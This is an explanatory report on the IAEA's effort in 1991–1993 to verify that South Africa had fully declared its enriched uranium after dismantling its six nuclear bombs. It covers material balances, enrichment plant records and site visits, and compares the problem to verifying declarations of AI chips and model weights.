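# Verifying that a renounced program was fully declared: South Africa's nuclear weapons and what an AI regime would need

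## What South Africa gave up and what completeness means

A state that gives up a weapons program and joins a treaty against such weapons usually begins by handing inspectors a list of what it holds. The inspectors can visit every listed site and measure what is there. It is much harder for them to judge whether the list is complete, because nobody has told them whether anything is missing or where it would be.

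The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, faced this problem in South Africa in 1991. The country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and then secretly dismantled them. It joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them, and sent the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and sites. The IAEA then spent almost two years checking whether the inventory was complete. When Barletta and Ellington (1999) compiled their chronology in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, no other country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, and none has done so since.

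### Why the uranium sets the limit

Natural uranium is almost entirely a mixture of two forms, or isotopes. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238, which cannot. The two behave alike in chemical reactions, so enrichment, the process of raising the share of uranium-235, relies on their small difference in weight. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and pass it through a long series of stages, each of which makes one stream a little richer in uranium-235 and another a little poorer. The poorest stream leaves as depleted uranium, or "tails", a waste that still contains some uranium-235.

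Uranium enriched to less than 20% uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most of it fuels reactors. At 20% or more, it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and bomb designers want far more than 20%. A single plant can make both. South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, the Y-plant, made uranium enriched to about 80% for the first bomb, 45% for the SAFARI-1 research reactor and 3.25% for test fuel for the Koeberg power station, according to Stumpf (1995). Waldo Stumpf headed the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that made the uranium. A larger, semi-commercial plant, the Z-plant, later made LEU for Koeberg.

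A short calculation shows how much uranium a bomb uses up. Whatever uranium-235 goes into a plant has to come out again, either in the product or in the tails (ignoring losses along the way). Say that *F* kilograms of natural uranium go in, that *P* kilograms of 80% uranium come out, and that the tails still hold 0.3%, a value chosen here for illustration:

*F* × 0.71% = *P* × 80% + (*F* − *P*) × 0.3%

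This gives *F*/*P* = 79.7/0.41, or about 194. Producing one kilogram of bomb uranium therefore takes about 194 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 193 kilograms of tails.

South Africa's bombs were gun-type devices, the simplest nuclear weapon design. A propellant charge fires one piece of HEU down a barrel into another. Each piece alone is too small to sustain a chain reaction, but together they are large enough to explode. This design uses a lot of HEU. According to Barletta and Ellington's chronology, the first device contained 55 kilograms of 80% HEU, which is 44 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount from which it cannot rule out that one nuclear explosive could be made, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU.

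A competent arms manufacturer can make the other parts of such a weapon, so the stock of HEU limits how many bombs a country can have. Stumpf recalled that after 1982 South Africa built less than one device a year, matching the output of the enrichment plant. The IAEA's dates fit this only loosely. They show a second device in 1982 and then none until 1987, a gap the agency attributed mostly to engineering and safety tests. The HEU stock therefore sets a maximum number of bombs but doesn't show how many were built. The maximum is what matters to an inspector, because a country that has accounted for all its HEU can't have a hidden bomb. If 55 kilograms are missing, it could have one, and that much uranium metal takes up only about three liters.

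### The program from 1969 to 1993

The program began in 1969, when the AEC's predecessor set up a committee to study the use of nuclear explosions in mining. The United States was developing "peaceful" nuclear explosives at the time. The minister of mining approved secret research in March 1971. In 1974 the prime minister redirected it toward a limited nuclear deterrent, according to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA's main public account of the program.

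Not everyone accepts the 1974 date. Stumpf held that the program officially stayed peaceful until about 1977. Barletta and Ellington collected other dates, including 1973, from a US intelligence report, and October 1978, from officials of ARMSCOR, the state arms company. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the program, told parliament it went back to "as early as 1974". The dispute is about intentions and makes little difference to the accounting, because the Y-plant delivered its first HEU only in January 1978.

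By then the AEC had a device but no HEU to put in it. It had finished the hardware in mid-1977 and planned a trial with depleted uranium in a shaft in the Kalahari desert. A Soviet satellite spotted the test site, foreign governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the site that August. The AEC completed a smaller device, its first with an HEU core, in November 1979. It remained a demonstration device, meant for an underground test rather than delivery by aircraft. In the first phase of the strategy that Stumpf described, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an attack threatened, it would tell the United States or other powers privately, and if they did not step in, it would reveal the weapon publicly or test one. The government never went beyond the first phase.

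ARMSCOR took over building the weapons in 1979 and finished its first device, the country's second, in December 1982. In September 1985 the government capped the program at seven gun-type devices. South Africa completed four more between 1987 and 1989. When the government stopped production in November 1989, the country had six completed devices, plus the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh.

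Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, attributed South Africa's decision to give up its bombs largely to the peace settlement in Angola and Namibia and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed the military threat the bombs were meant to counter. On 26 February 1990 de Klerk ordered in writing that the devices be dismantled and their uranium melted down. South Africa acceded to the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the weapons uranium went back to the AEC on the night of 5 September, after accession but before the country signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September. The public learned of the bombs only on 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament that they had existed.

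### Two tests of a declaration

The agreement of 16 September 1991 was a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons. Such an agreement puts all of a state's nuclear material under IAEA accounting and inspection, and it starts with a declaration that the agency calls the "initial report". All such agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153.

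Inspectors can test an initial declaration for correctness, meaning that what the state declared exists and is as described, and for completeness, meaning that the state declared everything it had to. Suppose a state owns ten containers of HEU and declares nine. Inspectors weigh and sample the contents of the nine, and every figure matches. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it omits a tenth container that holds enough material for a bomb.

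The IAEA's staff had to argue their way to the distinction between correctness and completeness. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a speaker named Laura (the transcript gives first names only) remembered a long discussion in the offices of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, over whether correctness already implied completeness. The group decided that it did not. Correctness meant that "if they said they had it, then they did". Completeness, as she recalled it, meant that the state had not diverted declared material to other uses and had no undeclared material or activities.

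Either the wording was not quite settled or people remember it imprecisely. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, counts the non-diversion of declared material under correctness and uses completeness only for what the state never declared. Her division is clearer, because inspectors checking for diversion start from a known quantity in a known place, and a search for undeclared material has to start without either.

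### Why inspectors had mostly checked correctness

Safeguards began in the 1960s as a service to exporters. A country that sold a reactor or its fuel wanted to know that the buyer was using them peacefully, so inspectors checked the items in the contract. South Africa lived under this arrangement until 1991. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), one of the inspectors who later examined the weapons program, lists what the IAEA regularly inspected there: SAFARI-1, a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, and the Koeberg power station. The IAEA never found weapons activity at those facilities. SAFARI-1 and the laboratory were at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, where the AEC built its first bomb in other buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter.

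Comprehensive agreements were meant to close this gap. INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Rockwood points out that its drafters rejected a proposal that inspections "shall be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". In practice, the IAEA continued much as before for about twenty years, checking the material accounts of each declared facility and drawing a separate conclusion for each. It looked for undeclared production inside declared facilities, especially research reactors, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

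Part of the reason was that material accountancy compares what should be in a plant with what is in it, so it needs a plant and a set of books to start from. Richard Hooper, who had managed the agency's reform program of the 1990s, describes the routine in the *IAEA Bulletin* (Hooper 2003). Inspectors verified that an initial report was correct, then applied safeguards location by location, tacitly assuming that the report was complete. The other part was a mistaken reading of the law. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* records the view that an inspector's role was limited to declared materials and points out that the text of the model agreement contradicts it.

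The discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons program discredited the old practice in 1991. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, yet the IAEA had failed to detect the program. South Africa signed its own agreement the same year, and in September 1991 the IAEA's member states asked the director general to verify the completeness as well as the correctness of the country's inventory. According to Hooper, assessing completeness became routine from then on. A speaker in the PNNL transcript remembers North Korea as the first case, but the dates of the decisions favor Hooper's account, since the corresponding resolution on North Korea came only in February 1993.

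Some states have since argued that a comprehensive agreement alone does not authorize the IAEA to check completeness, and that this authority comes only from the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that widens the information and access a state must give. Rockwood calls the argument disingenuous. She is defending a system she helped to build, but the South African request came almost six years before the protocol existed, which supports her. But a comprehensive agreement lacks tools for this work. It allows "special inspections" at places the state has not declared, and Kelley considers that right forfeited in practice because the agency has barely tried to use it in fifty years.

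Even an inspectorate with every tool cannot prove that nothing is hidden. Blix admitted this in the 1990s, and the IAEA promises "credible assurances" in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) but rules out absolute ones.

Completeness is also limited by definition to what a state had to declare, and South Africa did not have to declare its bombs. By the time the safeguards agreement took effect, only the metal from them was left. Kelley confirms that the country had to list its HEU but not explain where it came from or what it was for. Stumpf, who had an interest in the point, also argued that the treaty's obligations run from the date of accession and don't cover a program that ended earlier. So between October 1991 and March 1993, South Africa's declaration could have been legally complete without mentioning six nuclear weapons. The omission did not fool many people. One of the inspectors in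 the PNNL transcript said that nobody makes that much HEU just to feed one research reactor, and that without de Klerk's announcement the agency would have had to say so itself. Because a legally complete declaration may not answer the question the world wants answered, whoever drafts a new regime has to decide how far back the duty to declare should reach.

### The same question for advanced AI

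Drafters of an agreement on AI would face that choice. Companies build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, with specialized processors called AI chips. They install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. In a training run, the chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips that could each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training produces a file of the model's adjusted numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the trained model without repeating the training.

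A state that renounced frontier AI would have to declare its data centers, its chips and the weights it already had. Inspectors could test the declaration's correctness by visiting the listed buildings and counting the chips in them. To test its completeness, they would also have to check for undeclared data centers, chips stored in a warehouse, or a copy of the weights on a disk. Chips limit how much a state can train, roughly as HEU limits how many gun-type bombs it can build. The comparison does not hold for weights, because copying a file uses up no material and leaves the original in place.

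International agreements on AI have been proposed, but as of October 2026 no agreement in force requires a state to make an initial declaration of its data centers, AI chips and model weights, and no inspectorate has the task of checking one.

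## What South Africa declared in 1991 and the search for missing sites

South Africa sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October 1991. The report gave the country's inventory as of 30 September, two weeks after the safeguards agreement took effect. The date mattered because a state declares only what it holds on the cut-off day. By 30 September the last of the weapons uranium, melted into ingots, had been back at the AEC for more than three weeks.

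The report itemized the material at each facility and gave quantities. The AEC stated both the total weight of its uranium and the weight of uranium-235. One of the inspectors recalled in the PNNL transcript that the HEU came to some hundreds of kilograms. It varied in chemical form and enrichment, and part of it was already fuel for SAFARI-1.

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the agency's report on its completeness check, South Africa listed fifteen places. The electricity company Eskom owned the Koeberg power station, and the AEC owned the rest: SAFARI-1, the Z-plant, the decommissioned Y-plant, the plants that converted uranium and made fuel, several laboratories and two waste stores.

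South Africa's 1991 declaration left out some sites for ordinary legal reasons. It omitted two plants that produced yellowcake, the impure uranium oxide that mines sell, because the full reporting duties start only at a later stage of processing. It also omitted the Circle, ARMSCOR's weapons plant, where workers had cast and machined the HEU for the bombs. The Circle stood about 15 kilometers from Pelindaba, and *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) places it inside a vehicle testing center. Before the agreement took effect, ARMSCOR decontaminated the buildings and sent the melting and casting equipment to the AEC. On the cut-off day the Circle held no HEU to declare, and South Africa did not have to explain what its HEU had been for.

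In the CIA's *South Africa* (1991), an item in a secret daily digest dated 11 July, US intelligence analysts judged that the government had probably not decided whether to declare all its HEU. They thought it would be reluctant to declare any that it had made into weapon components. But the government had apparently already made its decision, because ARMSCOR was by then returning the metal from the melted-down cores to the AEC, in batches that ran from March to September 1991.

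### A request that came before the inventory

The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member states, adopted resolution 567 on 20 September 1991, ten days before the cut-off date. The resolution, published as *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1991), asked the director general to put the safeguards agreement into effect early and "to verify the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations and material". The members wanted a report within a year. The UN General Assembly made a similar request to the secretary-general that autumn.

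Members of the African National Congress (ANC), which would win the 1994 election, were among those who thought that joining the treaty was not enough. Pabian notes that they had Iraq and North Korea in mind.

The resolution's wording was open to interpretation. Stumpf (1995) read it as narrowly as he read the treaty, as covering material and facilities but not finished projects. The text supports him on the bombs themselves, since a dismantled bomb is not an installation. His reading is harder to defend for the Circle, which had housed HEU until early September. In the preamble, the members also stressed "full disclosure" of installations and materials, which is difficult to reconcile with silence about the plant where ARMSCOR had built the weapons.

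### Access by invitation

In November 1991 Blix appointed a team of senior safeguards staff to carry out the request. Between December and August 1992 the team met AEC officials three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna. South Africa first offered the operating records of the Y-plant, but the team said these were not enough. The AEC then agreed to open the accounting and operating records of both enrichment plants, its history of all uranium flows including imports, and its own past figures for unexplained losses. It also wrote a separate report on the completeness of its inventory.

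By September 1992 the IAEA could state that South Africa had let its team into every location the team had asked to see, including disused buildings and current research projects. South Africa was not legally required to grant all of this access. The agency could have demanded special inspections, but Stumpf argued that these very easily become confrontational. He pointed to Iraq and to North Korea, which refused inspectors access. South Africa instead offered what Kelley calls a transparency visit, in which the host admits inspectors voluntarily and neither side has to accuse the other.

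Accounts differ on how much access South Africa offered. The leader of the later weapons inspection, who appears in the PNNL transcript as Demetrius, remembered a letter that promised access "anytime, anyplace to anyone". Stumpf described the offer as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The IAEA's 1993 report describes a more limited offer of full access to places associated with the former weapons program and case-by-case access elsewhere. The report is probably closest to the actual terms, because the agency wrote it at the time for its member states. Under those terms, an undeclared site would most likely fall into the second category, where South Africa had kept the right to refuse access.

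South Africa seems never to have used that right. Kelley writes that it granted every request the weapons inspectors made in 1993. That September, the IAEA General Conference passed a further resolution asking the country to continue its "stated policy of full transparency". Still, an invitation is weaker than a right of access, since a government can withdraw it without breaking any agreement. Stumpf complained of unnecessary international pressure during the completeness check and thought this pressure could have derailed the process in other circumstances.

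### What stayed closed

Before 1991, South Africa had bought depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium abroad without IAEA safeguards. From the start, the AEC withheld the shipping documents from the inspectors to protect the sellers. The inspectors could therefore compare South African records with one another and with the material in store, but not with the sellers' invoices.

The gap was worth worrying about, because an enrichment plant needs far less feed if the feed is already partly enriched. Take uranium at 3.25%, the level of Koeberg fuel, and leave 0.3% in the tails. The formula used earlier for natural uranium then gives

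*F*/*P* = (80 − 0.3)/(3.25 − 0.3) ≈ 27

kilograms of feed for each kilogram of 80% HEU, against 194 for natural uranium. About 1.5 tonnes of unrecorded LEU would therefore supply the 55 kilograms in one of South Africa's bombs, where natural uranium would take nearly 11 tonnes.

The IAEA team had a partial substitute for the invoices. The AEC said it had imported LEU in 1981 and blended some of it up to the enrichment that Koeberg needed. Its records supported this, and the samples the team analyzed gave no sign that imported LEU had gone into the enrichment plants. This evidence addresses the most dangerous use of an unrecorded shipment, but it leaves open whether the AEC had recorded every shipment.

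Kelley describes two further limits that South Africa and the agency agreed on when the weapons program became public in 1993. First, inspectors could not investigate the foreign suppliers of the program's equipment, documents, computer codes, materials or expertise. South Africa had been under sanctions, so disclosure could have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in the country. Second, inspectors could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, because the answers might have revealed conventional military capabilities.

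Kelley considered the two limits reasonable and thought they did not impede the result. That seems fair for determining whether South Africa still had bombs, but the supplier limit ruled out investigating where the technology had come from and where it might go next. According to Kelley's technical history, in 1993 the Circle was pressing magnets of the size and strength used in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He thinks the work may have benefited the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

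The limit on delivery systems deprived the inspectors of a way to cross-check how many bombs South Africa had planned. South Africa had designed its bombs to fit either a glide bomb or a missile warhead, so a count of the casings and warheads it had ordered would have given an independent indication of that number. US personnel visited the missile program and destroyed much of it, but under a separate bilateral arrangement that no international body verified.

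### Looking for places that were not on the list

The completeness team visited nine of the fifteen listed places. It did not visit Koeberg, SAFARI-1 or the laboratory for highly radioactive material, because inspectors had covered those under older agreements. By September 1993, routine inspectors had carried out more than 150 inspections of the declared material.

At the Y-plant, the team confirmed that the AEC had removed the separation units that made HEU. Workers were preparing the empty space for laser enrichment experiments. The team also saw rotors, test stands, and a hall meant for 48 centrifuges that the AEC had never installed, all left from a centrifuge program that the AEC said it had abandoned in 1991.

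Eleven more places were not on South Africa's list, although it was open about most of them. They included workshops, component stores and the factory that made separating elements for the Z-plant. These were sensible places to look, because a hidden enrichment plant would need a source of parts. The search was still narrow. Nine of the eleven belonged to the AEC, and all the centrifuge sites the team reported on were at Pelindaba. In 1992 the completeness team did not visit Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town that Kelley later identified as a key supplier of centrifuge technology.

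To look further afield, inspectors needed to know where to go. The IAEA had no satellites, and nobody yet sold detailed satellite images, so it relied on what governments chose to pass on. The agency wrote that "information received" had led it to ask for a visit to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari, but did not name the source. It hardly needed a secret source, since the discovery of test preparations in the Kalahari had been public since 1977.

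Governments' contributions to the 1993 visits are better documented. A US expert briefed the team on the sites the US government knew about, and Kelley found the briefing only somewhat more detailed than the open literature. The US government received little information in return. Blix ordered that the findings stay inside the agency. When Kelley sent the US ambassador a short note saying the work was going well, the US mission returned it and told him not to write about the subject.

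The agency's 1992 statement that it had no other information suggesting undeclared sites was only as strong as the intelligence that member states had and were willing to share.

### Samples from the sites

The team also took environmental samples. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect dust and soil, and a laboratory checks the samples for microscopic particles of nuclear material. Removing every particle from a building is difficult, so the few that remain can reveal work that ended years earlier.

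Accounts differ on how much the sampling contributed. The IAEA recorded in 1992 that the team had taken "a number of" samples in and around Pelindaba and the Kalahari site. Kelley writes that environmental sampling "played almost no role in South Africa". He recalls one surprise, when inspectors found HEU at a firing site. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU, where one had contaminated the other.

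Both accounts can be true. The 1992 report shows that the team took samples, but it gives no separate results for them and does not explicitly base any conclusion on them. Kelley was judging how useful the samples were, and his experience came mainly from the weapons visits a year later. The records that might settle the matter for 1993 no longer exist. The IAEA lost most of its day-to-day files on those visits, and a clerk destroyed the ones that turned up in 2008.

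Sampling could also be expected to reveal little in South Africa. The method works best where any enriched particle is suspicious, but South Africa had declared hundreds of kilograms of HEU and the plants that made and processed it. Finding a particle of HEU at Pelindaba would have given inspectors almost no evidence about whether more HEU was hidden elsewhere.

### Building 5000 and the Mossel Bay reactor

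Building 5000 stood in the southwestern part of the Pelindaba site. The AEC told the team that its reactor development group had once run a "general purpose critical facility" there. In such a facility, physicists test their calculations by bringing nuclear material just to the point where it sustains a chain reaction, at very low power. The AEC said it had abandoned the facility in the early 1980s. The team found the building unoccupied, and it contained only some discarded equipment and a little radioactive waste from elsewhere on the site.

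The AEC's account of the building was true but incomplete. A year later the IAEA reported that the AEC had designed and built a critical facility as part of its weapons work in the years up to 1977. Kelley counts Building 5000 among the program's significant sites and places the critical assembly there. A reactor group and a bomb group can both use such a facility, so the cover story required no false equipment or rebuilding. It would also have given inspectors an innocent explanation for any traces of uranium they found.

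The AEC also mentioned that it had once chosen a site near Mossel Bay, on the south coast, for a research reactor and had later given up the project. The team did not visit the site because construction had not begun. In 1993 the agency learned that the plans for the reactor, at a place called Gouriqua, had included the possible production of plutonium, another bomb material, and of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase the power of a nuclear weapon. A visit to the almost undeveloped plot would not have revealed this, because the evidence was in the plans and in the memories of the people who had drawn them up.

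### The shed at Vastrap

The visit to Vastrap was the most instructive of the 1992 visits because the inspectors had come to the right place. Demetrius recalled in the PNNL transcript that the air force had the wrong coordinates on one trip to the test site and flew around looking for it. He gave no date and told this as a funny story while praising South African openness.

At the range, the team saw a square building about twenty meters wide, made of corrugated metal on a concrete floor. A large concrete ramp ran along one side of the floor and seemed to have been cast in place. Their hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team took samples inside and around it. The IAEA reported finding "no evidence that the location has been or is being used" for testing nuclear explosives.

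That sentence is accurate. As far as anyone has established, South Africa never tested a nuclear device there. But it had drilled two test shafts, finishing the first in November 1976 and the second in 1977. According to Stumpf's later account, a party went back in 1987 to inspect the shafts, because an underground test was still part of the government's deterrent strategy, and built a corrugated iron shed over one of them. His description fits the building the inspectors saw so well that they were almost certainly standing above a test shaft. Their report doesn't mention a shaft or any attempt to find out what was under the concrete.

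How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. If *p* is the probability, before the visit, that something is there, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then the probability after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspector thinks a site is equally likely to have a hidden shaft or not. If he would find an existing shaft nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. If he would find it only one time in five, the probability is still 44%. The team at Vastrap had a similar problem because it was looking for signs of an explosion, and an unused shaft under a concrete floor would produce none. The visit therefore provided very little evidence about whether South Africa had prepared for a test.

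None of this made the initial report incomplete, because an empty shaft contains no nuclear material. South Africa could declare all the uranium it was required to declare while its officials told inspectors that a building over a test shaft was a workshop.

The concealment still damaged trust. After de Klerk's speech in March 1993, the ANC welcomed the disclosure but was suspicious of it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington. The ANC kept asking questions about the program. Two members of the completeness team happened to be at the AEC on the day of the speech, and they saw the Circle for the first time the next day.

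The IAEA team first reported its conclusions in September 1992, more than six months before that visit. It had found "no evidence" that either the list of facilities or the inventory of material was incomplete. As far as is known, it was right on both counts. But it had not yet been inside the plant where ARMSCOR had made and stored its bombs, which would have been an obvious place to keep some HEU back. The site visits alone could not have justified much confidence that all the HEU was in the inventory. That confidence had to come from the production records, and the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants still showed apparent discrepancies then.

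## Checking the enriched uranium against the production records

To judge whether South Africa had declared all its HEU, the inspectors had to work out how much the country had made and compare that with what the AEC had in storage. They drew up a uranium-235 balance, which compares the amount of uranium-235 that went into a plant with the amount that came out. They also estimated how much HEU the machinery could have produced in the time it ran. Most of this work concerned the Y-plant, because no other South African plant had made HEU.

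### The uranium-235 balance

The balance extends the earlier calculation for a single kilogram of bomb uranium to everything a plant handled in its lifetime, including what stayed inside it:

*F x*<sub>F</sub> = *H x*<sub>H</sub> + *L x*<sub>L</sub> + *T x*<sub>T</sub> + *R x*<sub>R</sub> + *G*

*F* is the mass of uranium fed into the plant, and *x*<sub>F</sub> is its enrichment, the fraction that is uranium-235. *H*, *L* and *T* are the masses of HEU, LEU and tails that came out. *R* is the holdings, the uranium left in pipes and filters or put into waste drums. Multiplying each mass by its enrichment gives the uranium-235 in it. A real plant makes many batches at different enrichments, so each term is a sum over batches. *G* is the gap left after the inspector has filled in all the other terms.

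If *G* is positive, more uranium-235 went into the plant than anyone can account for. Somebody may have hidden HEU, but the operators may also have underestimated the uranium-235 in the tails, or gas may have leaked or stuck to the pipes. If *G* is negative, the records omit some of the feed or overstate a product.

Most of the error in this check comes from measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. In a hypothetical example, a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711%, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. It makes 500 kilograms of 90% HEU, which contains 450 kilograms of the uranium-235. The other 261 kilograms should be in the remaining 99.5 tonnes, so the tails should average about 0.262%. If the inspector's measurement of the tails is off by only 0.02 percentage points, the balance shifts by about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, close to one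 significant quantity. Weighing the HEU more carefully would not reduce this error.

A balance can also close while HEU is missing. If the operators bought uranium without recording it, enriched it, and hid both the product and the tails, the equation would omit all of that material and *G* would still be zero. This was plausible in South Africa, which mined its own uranium and withheld the shipping documents for its imports from the inspectors. An inspector therefore also needs a limit on production that does not depend on the uranium accounts.

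### How much the plant could have made

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. For *P* kilograms of product, *T* of tails and *F* of feed, the separative work is

*W* = *P V*(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *T V*(*x*<sub>T</sub>) − *F V*(*x*<sub>F</sub>), with *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one. The further the product and the tails are from the feed in composition, the more work the separation takes. A plant's size limits how much of this work it can do in a month, regardless of what its operators record in the uranium accounts.

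The Y-plant's tails averaged about 0.456%. With natural uranium as feed, a kilogram of 80% HEU then takes about 141 units, and the 55 kilograms in South Africa's first bomb about 7,800. The physicist Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, made the most detailed public reconstruction of the plant's output. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, put its productive work at about 149,000 units over some 121 months, or roughly 1,230 a month. On those figures, anyone who wanted to make an extra bomb core in secret would have had to hide about six months of the whole plant's output. (Cochran derived his total from the tails, so it indicates the scale but is not an independent check.)

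Plants seldom run at full capacity, so to estimate the most a plant could realistically have produced, inspectors need to know how long it ran, how many of its separation stages were working and how fast the operators fed uranium into it. They can also check the records against electricity use, because the South African process consumed a great deal of power. Months of unrecorded production would have raised electricity use well above what the declared output required.

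The IAEA received electricity data only for the years since 1980. These data therefore can't be used to check the plant's first HEU production run, which lasted from January 1978 to August 1979 and supplied the core of the first device.

### The Y-plant's working life

The operators started the first stages at the end of 1974 and ran the complete plant from March 1977. They could not withdraw any HEU until ten months later, because enrichment builds up slowly from stage to stage and the top of the plant has to reach its working level before HEU can be withdrawn. During that time the plant took in feed and discharged tails but yielded no HEU.

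The plant broke down in August 1979 when uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the equipment. Stumpf called the reaction "massive". The plant restarted in April 1980, but the AEC did not withdraw HEU again until July 1981. In its 1992 report, the IAEA gave only technical problems as the reason for the interruption.

After the restart, the plant ran for fifteen months before delivering any new HEU, according to its own records. At the average rate implied by Cochran's estimates, nearly 7 kilograms of uranium-235 a month, normal production over that period would have yielded about 100 kilograms. The delay has a good innocent explanation, since the original start-up had taken ten months and this time the operators were restarting a damaged plant. But the inspectors needed the detailed logs to confirm it, because the compressors use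 electricity whether or not anyone is drawing off product.

Output also varied later because the AEC installed improved separating elements, briefly fed the plant with depleted uranium, and spent the second half of 1986 making LEU for test fuel. Cochran adds that the AEC later recycled the uranium from its first weapon through the plant to purify it and raise its enrichment. Adding up the product figures without accounting for this recycling would count about 44 kilograms of uranium-235 twice.

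The records filled so many volumes that the team could not check every entry in 1992. It checked randomly chosen records for general consistency and examined in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. One inspector, identified as Rich in the PNNL transcript, recalled having to recreate fifteen years of operations "with hand calculators".

The production records also bear on the suspicion that South Africa tested a nuclear weapon in 1979. On 22 September that year, a US satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, which is typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Kelley writes that South Africa probably did not have enough HEU for a test by then, and that the IAEA team's analysis of the enrichment records supported this. Sources disagree on when the plant had produced enough for a first weapon. Cochran says by the end of 1978, while the IAEA says the second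 half of 1979. But production stopped in August 1979, and the AEC completed a device with an HEU core in November. A September test would have required a second core, so the records are good evidence against a test, although they come from the years without electricity data.

### Why the inspectors believed the records

A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for at least five years. The Y-plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. Demetrius, the team leader in the PNNL transcript, said that luckily the South Africans "hadn't followed the rules". This was a little unfair, because the rules allow a state to keep records for longer, and no such agreement covered the plant before September 1991. But the inspectors were lucky that the AEC had kept more than the last five years of records. Otherwise they would have had records for only about a third of the months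 in which the plant made HEU, and could not have drawn up a lifetime balance.

South Africa had had time and a motive to forge its old records, so the team first looked for contradictions among them. It compared transfers between facilities with the feed and product registers, and both with the logs of stage availability and electricity use. In 1992 the IAEA found all of these consistent with one another and with the declared production. Forging such a consistent set takes a lot of work. To remove one batch of HEU from the records, a forger would have to lower the recorded feed or raise the recorded tails to match, then shorten the recorded running time or invent a fault, and make the same changes in every register that other people had kept.

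The team also had samples of the paper and ink dated. South Africa would not let the original archive leave the country, but it handed over several thousand copies and some samples of the originals. Demetrius recalled that the IAEA gave pieces to the FBI and to agencies in other countries. Their experts reported in Vienna, and all of them had arrived at the right dates.

Rich said he had never doubted the records. After reading the logs for a while, he began to recognize the operators by their idiosyncrasies, and he did not think anyone could fake those. This is only one man's impression, though he had studied the records for a long time and understood them.

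These methods are much better at detecting records forged in 1991 than false figures entered in 1980, because ink dating cannot expose a false entry made on the day itself. The best argument against such entries is that South Africa was refusing to let inspectors into the Y-plant and had little reason to expect an audit, while its engineers needed true figures to run a difficult process. Somebody could still have diverted HEU without telling the people who kept the logs, but then the recorded production would not match the HEU in the store.

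### The depleted uranium nobody had measured properly

The AEC had drawn up its own balances for years, alongside its financial audits, and reported the results to its management board. It paid close attention to the HEU, which was valuable, but nobody thought the depleted uranium tails were worth much. The IAEA found that the AEC's methods for the enriched product met the safeguards standards of the time, but the AEC had no formal program for checking its measurements of the depleted uranium.

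The AEC also did not know exactly how much uranium was inside the plant at any moment. It lacked suitable instruments to measure this, and the managers did not want to interrupt production to drain the condensers. The AEC gave the team its yearly figures for unexplained losses, but the team left them out of its evaluation because they were too uncertain.

The tails sat in large cylinders as solid uranium hexafluoride. Stumpf counted more than 270 cylinders, and Cochran about 600. How the operators filled them matters more than this difference. Cochran describes five or six layers in a typical cylinder, and the enrichment of the tails ranged from 0.2% to 0.6% over the plant's lifetime. The AEC had never mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer could differ a lot from the cylinder's average.

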